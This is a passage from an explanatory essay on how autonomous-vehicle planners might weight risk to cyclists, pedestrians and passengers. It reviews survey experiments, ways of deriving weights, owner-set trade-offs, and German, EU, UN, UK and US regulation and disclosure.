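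People were less keen to own such a car. In a survey of 259 people, those who imagined riding with a relative rated their likelihood of buying a car on a scale up to 100. Their median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them both. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points as a choice for other people, but only 33 as a choice for themselves.

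People were less willing to buy a self-driving car if the government required such cars to minimise deaths. Among 393 participants, the median likelihood of buying was 21 under that rule, compared with 59 if the government left the programming alone. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the rule might delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. But the participants were paid 25 cents to imagine buying a product that wasn't on sale, and the researchers warned that these attitudes might not last.

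The Moral Machine, an online platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented similar dilemmas to 2.3 million people, who made almost 40 million choices. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reviews the results. The chance of being spared was 51 percentage points higher for the larger group than for the smaller one, 49 points higher for younger people than for older ones, and 35 points higher for people who obeyed the law than for those who didn't. It was only 10 points higher for pedestrians than for passengers.

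These figures are a poor basis for a planner's weights. Every death in the scenarios was certain, and no option saved time. The participants were volunteers, and a law professor quoted in Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* ("Which ethics should autonomous cars follow?") notes that the researchers called the sample international but not representative.

The platform also forced people to favour one side. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let 843 Americans choose to treat both sides equally, 61.1% did so rather than spare the young or the old. Sources disagree about whether the same people wanted to save the larger number of lives. Paulo and colleagues report that 81.6% did and 17.9% chose equality, while Hölzer reads the supplementary data the other way round. An earlier experiment by Bigman and Gray, in which 60% chose to save more lives, fits the figures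 Paulo and colleagues give. But Paulo and colleagues also write that people preferred equality on everything except obeying the law, which fits Hölzer's reading. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak support for a rule that counts lives.

### Asking about chances instead of certain deaths

In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked whether a car should minimise the chance of an accident or balance that chance against how bad the accident would be. Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), explains that 1,011 people in the United States each judged one case. In the ordinary trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley from five people towards one. In other cases, the five had a chance of escaping. When that chance was 80%, 49% of participants would still divert the trolley and kill the one.

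In another version, closer to driving, an empty driverless car approaches a narrow stretch of road with five workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of an accident is always 1% for the single worker, and 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2% for the group. When both chances were 1%, 90% of participants chose to endanger the single worker. That share fell as the group's risk fell, almost exactly as in the trolley version, even though the risks were about 100 times smaller.

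These answers conflict with a policy of only minimising the chance of an accident. Under that policy, a car should move towards the group when the group's chance is 0.2%, but about half the participants disagreed. If an accident kills everyone it involves, the expected number of deaths is then the same on both sides, because 5 × 0.2% equals 1 × 1%. We would expect an even split if people cared only about total risk and so had no reason to prefer either side.

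Answers like these could set a weight in the Munich planner. Let p be the risk to each worker in the group and q the risk to the single worker. If w_B is the weight on total risk and w_E the weight on inequality, the planner is indifferent between the two sides when

p / q = (w_B + 2w_E) / (5w_B + 2w_E)

The worst-off term makes no difference, because it ignores probability and somebody could die on either side. With q at 1%, the planner drives closer to the group once the group's risk falls below these values:

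| Weights | Group's risk at the switch |
|---|---|
| Total risk only | 0.20% |
| Geisslinger's survey weights (0.53 and 0.12) | 0.27% |
| Equal weights | 0.43% |
| Inequality only | 1.00% |

Participants split evenly at 0.2%, which puts the median participant close to the first row and implies almost no weight on inequality. Participants also gave little support to protecting whoever faces the highest individual risk. That rule would send the car towards the group in every version where the group's chance was below 1%, but no version had a clear majority in favour of this.

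Respondents disagreed more than the middle of the sample suggests, though. The share who would endanger the single worker fell from 90% to about half before the expected deaths were equal, so roughly four in ten people seem to give some weight to equality or to avoiding accidents altogether. Because each person judged only one case, the experiment can't show where any individual would switch.

### Placing a car between two others

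*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports an experiment on everyday driving with 1,807 people in Germany. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. Moving it towards one road user raised the chance of hitting them, and the middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision. Any collision would kill everyone involved. The scenarios varied in how many people were in the other cars, whether one of the two road users was a cyclist, and whether participants had to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car.

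On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more occupants. According to the researchers' fitted lines, changing the occupants from equal numbers to five against one shifted an empty car by about 9 steps and a car carrying the participant by about 6. This difference was not statistically significant. People riding in the car were therefore willing to leave the middle and raise their own chance of dying to reduce the chance of a worse crash. They probably understood the risk to themselves, because 92% of the 108 participants in a follow-up knew that the middle was safest for them.

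This seems to contradict the finding that people want to buy cars that protect them, but people may find it easier to accept a slightly higher risk than certain death. It is also easy to be generous in a survey, and the researchers suggest repeating the test with participants who lose money whenever their car crashes. A real planner might require only a small sacrifice, since considering other people raised the car's own risk cost by less than a tenth in the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues.

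The cyclist got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Since the cyclist and the car's occupant would each die if hit, the extra room couldn't reflect the cyclist's greater vulnerability. So the result doesn't support adding a large extra weight for cyclists to a harm model that already accounts for how easily they are hurt.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports similar results from almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority balanced the chance of an accident against its severity, and the conflict between approving of a car and wanting to ride in it disappeared. Participants did not give cyclists a bonus beyond their vulnerability in any country. In the Moral Machine experiment, people's choices about whom to save had differed markedly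 between cultures, so a single set of weights may be easier to agree on for everyday risks than for crashes.

A position on the slider still isn't a weight. Suppose each step towards one car multiplies the chance of hitting it by g and divides the chance of hitting the other by g. If people shift the car x steps away from the fuller vehicle, and this is the best position by their own values, they count its occupants together as g²ˣ times as important as the one person on the other side. For the shift of about 9 steps (8.7 before rounding), this gives:

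| Change in the chance per step | Implied weight on five people compared with one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 5.2 |

A planner that minimises total risk would use a weight of 5. The same shift can therefore mean that participants barely cared how many people were at risk, or that they counted every life equally. Which it means depends on how steeply the chances changed and how well participants judged this from the red bars on the screen.

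### Turning answers into weights

The most direct method is to ask people how much each principle matters and use the answers as weights. Geisslinger based the Munich planner's later weights on an online survey. But because the planner's terms differ greatly in size, such weights may not give each principle the influence people intended. It would be more reliable to ask people about concrete choices, such as the one between the five workers and the one, and calculate which weights reproduce their answers.

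Even then, people may respond to something that the planner doesn't measure. Krügel describes a survey of 1,138 Americans in which some participants learned that with one option, but not the other, the car would stop after a collision, call the police and record what happened. This changed which option they preferred, although it didn't affect who died. Fitting risk weights to those answers would treat a dislike of hit-and-runs as a view about risk.

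Surveys also leave people out. The German slider study covered ages 18 to 69, and 93% of its participants had a driving licence. It left out children, who are harder to detect automatically, and people over 69, who are more easily injured.

Another method is to show people two trajectories and ask which is better. An analyst can then fit weights with the same kind of formula that auditors use for recorded driving. Suppose 75% of people prefer waiting 8 seconds behind a cyclist to passing with a risk of 5 in a million, but only 25% prefer waiting when the risk is 1 in a million. The fitted model estimates that people would be evenly split at a risk of 3 in a million, so the exchange rate is 8 / 0.000003, or about 2.7 million seconds per unit of harm.

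Viewers can't see a risk of 3 in a million in a video. They see a gap and a delay, so their answers reflect how dangerous the gap looks. The analyst could state the risk in words, but people may not grasp the difference between 1 and 5 in a million. The viewpoint may matter too, because if every video is filmed from the passenger seat, the weights may reflect how a close pass feels to the passenger. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* deals with this by giving people roles. In this 2025 survey of 116 people in the United States and Canada, 57 answered as pedestrians and 59 as passengers, and the researchers compared how safe each group thought a slow self-driving cart's movements were. The sample came from an online work platform, so it would have missed many people who rarely use computers.

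Both methods collect preferences without the reasons behind them. In Krügel's review of the criticism, the philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that ethics has to evaluate the arguments for each option. Deliberation would address this by having cyclists, drivers, disabled people, engineers and others hear evidence and argue before they propose a rule. They might propose a range, such as counting a cyclist's risk one to two times as much as a passenger's, and engineers would still have to pick a number within it. Deliberation also favours people who can spare a weekend, and its organisers decide which groups to invite.

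Experts can help to define the words in such a rule. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, interviewed specialists in philosophy, AI and cognitive science about whether and how to build ethical principles into machines. The thesis also proposes a decision model for self-driving vehicles, with a list of value-laden terms that need technical definitions. "Vulnerable" would be a typical example, because a planner can't give vulnerable road users extra protection until somebody decides whether the term includes motorcyclists, or a child in the back of another car. The resulting definitions and requirements determine whom a weight applies to, but not how large it should be. The interviewees were also people who study these systems, and a wheelchair user might define "vulnerable" differently.

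### Letting the owner set the trade-off

An "ethical knob" would let each owner choose how much the car favours its occupants over everyone else. Tesla's driving profiles already let drivers choose how assertively their cars drive, but with the knob, owners would openly set the trade-off between their occupants' risk and other people's.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, tested something close to this. Participants programmed their own simulated car to either hit a wall, endangering themselves, or continue towards five pedestrians. In one experiment, 111 people could set the level of risk to the pedestrians above which the car would choose the wall. The higher the risk to themselves, the higher they set this threshold, but it rose by less than one percentage point for each extra point of their own risk.

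The slope of that line implies how much weight owners give their own risk relative to each pedestrian's. Someone who counts all six people equally would choose the wall whenever each pedestrian's risk was more than a fifth of their own, which is a slope of 0.2. A slope of 0.5 would mean that owners count their own risk 2.5 times as much as each pedestrian's, and a slope of 1 would mean five times.

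A fixed weight can't capture everything these owners did, however. In another experiment, 94 people faced equal risks to themselves and the pedestrians, ranging from 10% to 90%. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two risks leads to the same choice at every level, because both weighted risks grow in proportion. But the participants became less willing to hit the wall as the risks rose. A weight fitted to these high risks could make a car protect its owner more than the same people would want at the tiny risks of ordinary driving.

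Pedestrians have no say in which setting an owner chooses, although it affects how much danger they face. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that owners would also be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they all choose to protect themselves and all end up less safe. Gogoll and Müller want an outside institution to impose the setting. De Melo and colleagues found owners less selfish than this argument would suggest. Owners were also more willing to risk themselves when other owners seemed to do the same, although those other owners were computer scripts. If the effect holds in real traffic, a cautious default setting might influence many owners without being compulsory.

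### Whose judgement should count

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue in their 2025 book that neither moral theory nor majority opinion should settle the matter alone. Hölzer explains that they start from a method in which a policy gains support the more it reflects public preferences and fits established moral theories, then add human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, Moral Machine responses favoured saving the young, but most participants chose to treat people equally when given that option. Utilitarians might also favour the young, while Kantians would forbid distinguishing by age. Human rights law prohibits discrimination, so Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age.

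Hölzer supports consulting the public but finds the method incomplete. It doesn't specify how to balance the public's preferences against theories, and human rights can rule out some policies without identifying the best of those that remain. For example, a human right to equality rules out a lower weight for old people but doesn't determine whether the weight on the inequality term should be 0.12 or 0.33.

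His larger objection is that policy has to fit what cars can do. Current systems can't reliably detect age or social status, and sometimes they can't even count the people in front of them. A rule to save the larger group may therefore fail when a parked van hides two people in that group. Hölzer wants policymakers to rely on studies whose scenarios reflect these limits. He also argues that cars should brake by default, rather than swerve, when a crash is imminent. A car that swerves has to estimate the danger to people in its new path, some of whom it may not have detected, and it may lose control if it leaves the road. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and says the views are his own.

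Braking is a sensible default in an emergency, but Krügel and Uhl point out that "hitting the brakes" can't settle how to distribute risk in everyday traffic. Hölzer himself warns that a system that minimises the number of crashes could shift danger from people in cars to vulnerable road users. His argument therefore restricts what the car should do in the last second before a crash, but public preferences could still inform the weights it uses the rest of the time.

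Other critics doubt that a majority should make this decision. Krügel's review cites Björn Lundgren's objection that surveyed preferences can be immoral, for instance racist. Even decent preferences can be unfair to a minority. If 90% of people rarely cycle and would accept more danger to cyclists in return for shorter trips, weights based on a survey would give cyclists' safety a low priority, although cyclists would bear the added risk. Koopman and Widen, who write about the safety of automated vehicles, hold that developers must limit the transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups even if overall risk falls.

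Krügel and Uhl reply that the judgements of a representative sample could count as a kind of collective agreement, because people give them before they are in a particular situation. That is a good reason to prefer a survey to a decision by a driver in a hurry. But people usually know whether they cycle or drive, so they aren't judging from a neutral position, and averaging their answers doesn't mean that each person has consented.

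Theory can't entirely replace public choice either. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* finds a moral argument for each of the three main options in a dilemma, which are sacrificing the user, protecting the user and choosing at random. One compromise would be to use surveys only to set the weights, and to limit each person's yearly risk to a level that no majority could raise. Cyclists would have a strong claim to help set that limit.

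## What laws and official guidance require

Most of the main rules for automated vehicles set an overall level of safety. Some also ban certain distinctions between people, such as giving an old person's life less weight than a young person's. A few advisory documents recommend that developers disclose how their vehicles make decisions. The main rules don't limit each person's yearly risk, though lawmakers could set such a limit, and none of these texts specifies how much a planner may endanger a cyclist to save a passenger 8 seconds.

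### Germany's ethics code and driving law

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, licensing such cars is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. In an unavoidable crash, a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. It must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, though it allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

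Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority when some kind of damage is unavoidable. If danger to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

The Munich planner's harm model already fits these rules, because it scores damage to property and animals as zero and leaves out age and sex. Engineers whose planners use age or sex to choose between victims would have to remove those inputs. But the rules don't affect the 8 seconds, because they apply only when harm is unavoidable, and a car behind a cyclist can avoid harm by waiting.

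In ordinary driving, German traffic regulations require drivers to take age into account by slowing down and being ready to brake around children and older people. A planner therefore has to take extra care around a child 50 metres ahead, but ignore the child's age once it can only choose whom to endanger. One fixed set of weights can't do both, so engineers need a separate rule for emergencies and a definition of when an emergency begins.

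The ban also does nothing about detectors that miss children more often than adults. Hölzer argues that engineers can reduce some unequal treatment of this kind but not eliminate it, so policymakers have to decide how much is acceptable.

The act omits the commission's rule that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. A planner that minimises total risk could break this rule by steering towards a pedestrian on the pavement to protect two passengers. To prevent that, engineers would have to limit how much risk the planner can shift onto uninvolved people, and decide who counts as uninvolved.

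### European recommendations and type approval

In 2020 a European Commission expert group published 20 non-binding recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles. The group wanted these vehicles to put no category of road user in more danger than human drivers do, and to help correct the inequality between protected and vulnerable road users. To follow this advice, a developer would have to estimate risk separately for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in vehicles, and adjust the planner's weights if any category faced more danger than it does from human drivers.

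The EU's 2022 regulation on type approval, the check a vehicle model must pass before it can be sold, is binding. Like German law, it bans weighting people by personal characteristics in emergencies. It also forbids prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside, and it calls for the vehicle's collision-avoidance strategy to account for how vulnerable people are.

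The Munich team's "selfish" planner, which counts only the risk to its own car, would break the rule on people outside the car. An approval authority might not notice this on a test track, because the selfish planner usually drives almost exactly like the one that counts the risk to everyone. To detect the difference, the authority would need the planner's weights or a very large number of simulated scenarios.

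The regulation also gives, as an example, an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At the 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision per pass used earlier, a car that passed one cyclist an hour would reach this limit if one collision in 100 killed the cyclist. But the limit covers all deaths together, so a fleet that drove 100 million hours could cause ten deaths without exceeding it, even if all ten were cyclists.

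In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 39003, voluntary guidance on ethics and the safety of autonomous vehicles. It lists matters for designers to consider but doesn't prescribe what the vehicle should decide, so a team that has thought about its planner's weights could follow the guidance without changing any of them.

### The UN regulation

The United Nations has approved rules for fully automated driving, but they aren't yet in force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN vehicle forum adopted them in June 2026 and expected them to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month period on 30 July, so the rules can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Draft Regulation 185 will count as adopted after that period unless more than a fifth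 of the participating countries have objected.

A parallel text, called a global technical regulation, covers countries that belong to a different vehicle agreement, including the United States. It doesn't take effect automatically in those countries. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it and must give notice if it decides it can't.

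Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They will do this mainly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the approach relies more on safety cases, company processes and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

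This leaves engineers a lot of freedom. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar difference within an earlier UN regulation. The regulation sets a specific following distance, which an engineer can program as a hard constraint, but gives no strict metrics for its general requirements.

Guidance could make the general terms more precise. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (May 2026) proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. This is close to the Munich definition of risk, and neither depends on who is harmed. Officials were still reviewing the guidance in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

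The definition of "other road user" is also in dispute. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals, which could make it harder to give a dog's injury a weight of zero. Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts put off the decision, though the draft already lists animal behaviour among the things a car may have to deal with.

### Britain's draft safety principles

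Britain has a draft rule on how risk is shared. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must consider a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full legal framework should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

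Principle 6 includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The hypothetical Fleet B described earlier would probably not meet this requirement, because it hit 40% more cyclists than human drivers did, even though it had 68% fewer crashes overall. Waymo's cars probably would meet it, based on company research cited in the consultation, which found that over 56.7 million miles they had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers.

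The word "disproportionate" is ambiguous. Suppose a fleet halves the risk to everyone else but raises the risk to cyclists by 5%. The wording of the principle might permit this, since the increase is small compared with the benefit. The government's explanation is stricter and rules out safety gains that make any group less safe. An engineer would need to know which reading applies before deciding how much room to leave a cyclist.

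The principle will also be hard to check against crash records. The government rejected a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. The problem is worse for any single group, such as cyclists.

Under another principle, data from human drivers used to judge whether a vehicle is safe should represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. If developers applied the same standard to training recordings, they would have to remove drivers who pass cyclists closer than the law allows. The draft leaves out explainability, which the government thinks other rules can handle better.

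### Federal and state rules in the United States

The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive. In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation promised the first ones in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle meets the requirements. Such a test could set a minimum gap for passing a cyclist, which a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk doesn't.

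The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. PolicyRisk reports that the bill would stop states from blocking the sale of vehicles that have the required safety case but would leave states in control of traffic law. The bill had not advanced past a subcommittee by June 2026, and Congress Docket's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists its last action as 10 February.

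California already requires permits for driverless cars, and several states are writing rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

### Traffic rules that set exact limits

Ordinary traffic law specifies how much room to leave a cyclist more precisely than any of the safety standards. German drivers must leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist in towns. Britain's Highway Code recommends the same distance at speeds up to 30 mph, and California's minimum is three feet (0.91 metres). A planner can treat each of these distances as a hard constraint.

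If the error in predicting the cyclist's sideways position has the 0.5-metre standard deviation used earlier, the cyclist is about 25 times as likely to stray across the whole gap at three feet as at 1.5 metres. The probabilities are 3.4% and 0.13%.

The Highway Code also lets a driver cross the solid line in the middle of the road, if the road is clear, to overtake a cyclist riding at 10 mph or less. The cyclist in the earlier example rides at 5 m/s, or about 11 mph, so a car that followed the code would have to wait, however long the delay. If the cyclist were riding at 9 mph, the car could pass even to save a single second. Traffic rules like this one set a fixed limit, as the risk thresholds described earlier do.

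### Why a safety level leaves the sharing of risk open

A rule against unreasonable risk doesn't determine who bears the risk that remains. A standard for society as a whole adds everyone's harm together, so a risk can meet the standard even if it falls mostly on people who gain nothing from it.

Careful drivers make different choices, so comparing the car with a careful driver doesn't settle the question either. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding version of this standard for automated lane keeping, based on the driving skill needed to enter training as a driving examiner. Two people at that level might both pass a cyclist safely, one after waiting 5 seconds and the other after 30. An engineer applying the standard would have no reason to copy one rather than the other.

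It is also only a minimum, so a company can meet it and still use part of the benefit of its cars' faster reactions to save passengers time, as in the earlier example of close passes.

British legal reformers also considered requiring cars to be as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault. A standard based on fault would give developers less reason to protect a cyclist who makes a mistake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same weakness, because it is designed only to keep the car from causing a collision.

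### Who should pay for risks that society accepts

Under the German legal doctrine of permitted risk, some dangerous activities are lawful because society benefits from them. Keiichi Ito applies the doctrine to automated driving in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Ito argues that society has accepted the dangers of motor traffic for its own benefit but has held individual drivers responsible for nearly all the resulting accidents, which becomes untenable once software replaces the driver's judgement. Ito proposes that the public authorities that approve and supervise the vehicles be liable instead, using money from a fund that manufacturers pay into, as in compensation schemes for nuclear damage.

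The proposal would put responsibility on the bodies that decide which vehicles may use the road. It would also compensate a cyclist without requiring proof that a particular engineer was careless.

But shifting liability to a public fund could weaken a manufacturer's reason to choose careful weights. If every manufacturer paid the same contribution, one whose cars passed cyclists more closely would keep the benefit of faster trips while the fund paid for the injuries. Contributions could rise with each company's injury record, as insurance premiums do. Manufacturers would then bear much of the cost again, so the shift to public liability would change less than it seems to.

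Ito's account of the present system is also more convincing about who is blamed than about who pays. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries even when not at fault, and compulsory insurance spreads the cost among many people.

A cyclist might object to the idea of permission itself, because under Ito's proposal the law would treat the accident as justified even though the cyclist got none of the 8 seconds and never agreed to the risk. The authority may not have knowingly agreed to it either, since it may have approved the car under a general standard without seeing how the planner trades risk against delay. Public liability would give authorities a strong reason to ask for that information, but also a reason to avoid finding fault with vehicles they had approved.

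### The dispute over disclosing weights

Existing and proposed rules mostly require companies to give evidence of safety to regulators, not to explain their trade-offs to the public.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it would have developers disclose |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics code | Advisory | Transparent guidance for programming, with independent review |
| EU expert recommendations | Advisory | Explanations of decisions, and algorithms open to audit |
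| EU type approval | In force | Design documents and safety evidence, to the authority |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting adoption | Safety case and monitoring reports, to the authority |
| UK safety principles | Draft | No explanation of decisions |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Bill, in committee in June | Safety case, to the regulator |

Only the two advisory documents clearly address how developers decide what a vehicle should do. A safety case could include the weights and the reasons for them, but a company could also argue that its vehicle is safe without mentioning either.

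Safety advocates object that companies may keep even this evidence to themselves. According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Congress that the draft SELF DRIVE Act didn't require companies to submit safety cases routinely. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) added that the draft would let manufacturers hide the details of crashes and leave out incidents that don't end in a crash. A car that regularly passes people too closely might then go unnoticed until it hits somebody.

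Courts may obtain more under the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence to an injured person who has a plausible claim, with protection for trade secrets. A cyclist could ask for the planner's weights this way, but only after being injured.

The case for mandatory disclosure is that people can't dispute a trade-off they don't know about, and crash statistics don't reveal it. Road authorities already publish the values they use in such trade-offs, and a company whose software makes similar ones on public roads has no obvious claim to greater secrecy.

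Companies can answer that weights are trade secrets developed over years of testing. This is a better argument against publishing the code than against publishing the trade-offs it implies. A competitor would learn little about how to build the planner from knowing that a car waits up to 20 seconds behind a cyclist, and a regulator could examine the code in confidence. But a written exchange rate could count against the company in court, so the company has a reason never to calculate one.

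Gaming is a more serious problem. A company could publish a higher weight on cyclists' safety and cancel it out with lower risk estimates. Road users could take advantage too, for instance by stepping out in front of cars they know will always stop.

Weights are also hard to interpret without knowing their units and the planning horizon, and a learned planner may have no weight on risk. A rule requiring companies to publish their weights would therefore burden those with readable planners and reveal almost nothing about the others.

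Disclosing how a car behaves in standard scenarios would avoid much of this difficulty. For each software version, a company could report how long the car waits behind a cyclist, how much room it leaves when it passes, and how much risk the pass adds for the cyclist and the passengers. This also works for learned planners, and a regulator can check the reported figures with the audit methods described earlier. The regulator would have to specify the harm model along with the scenarios, because a company that chose its own harm model could make a close pass look safe by leaving out minor injuries.
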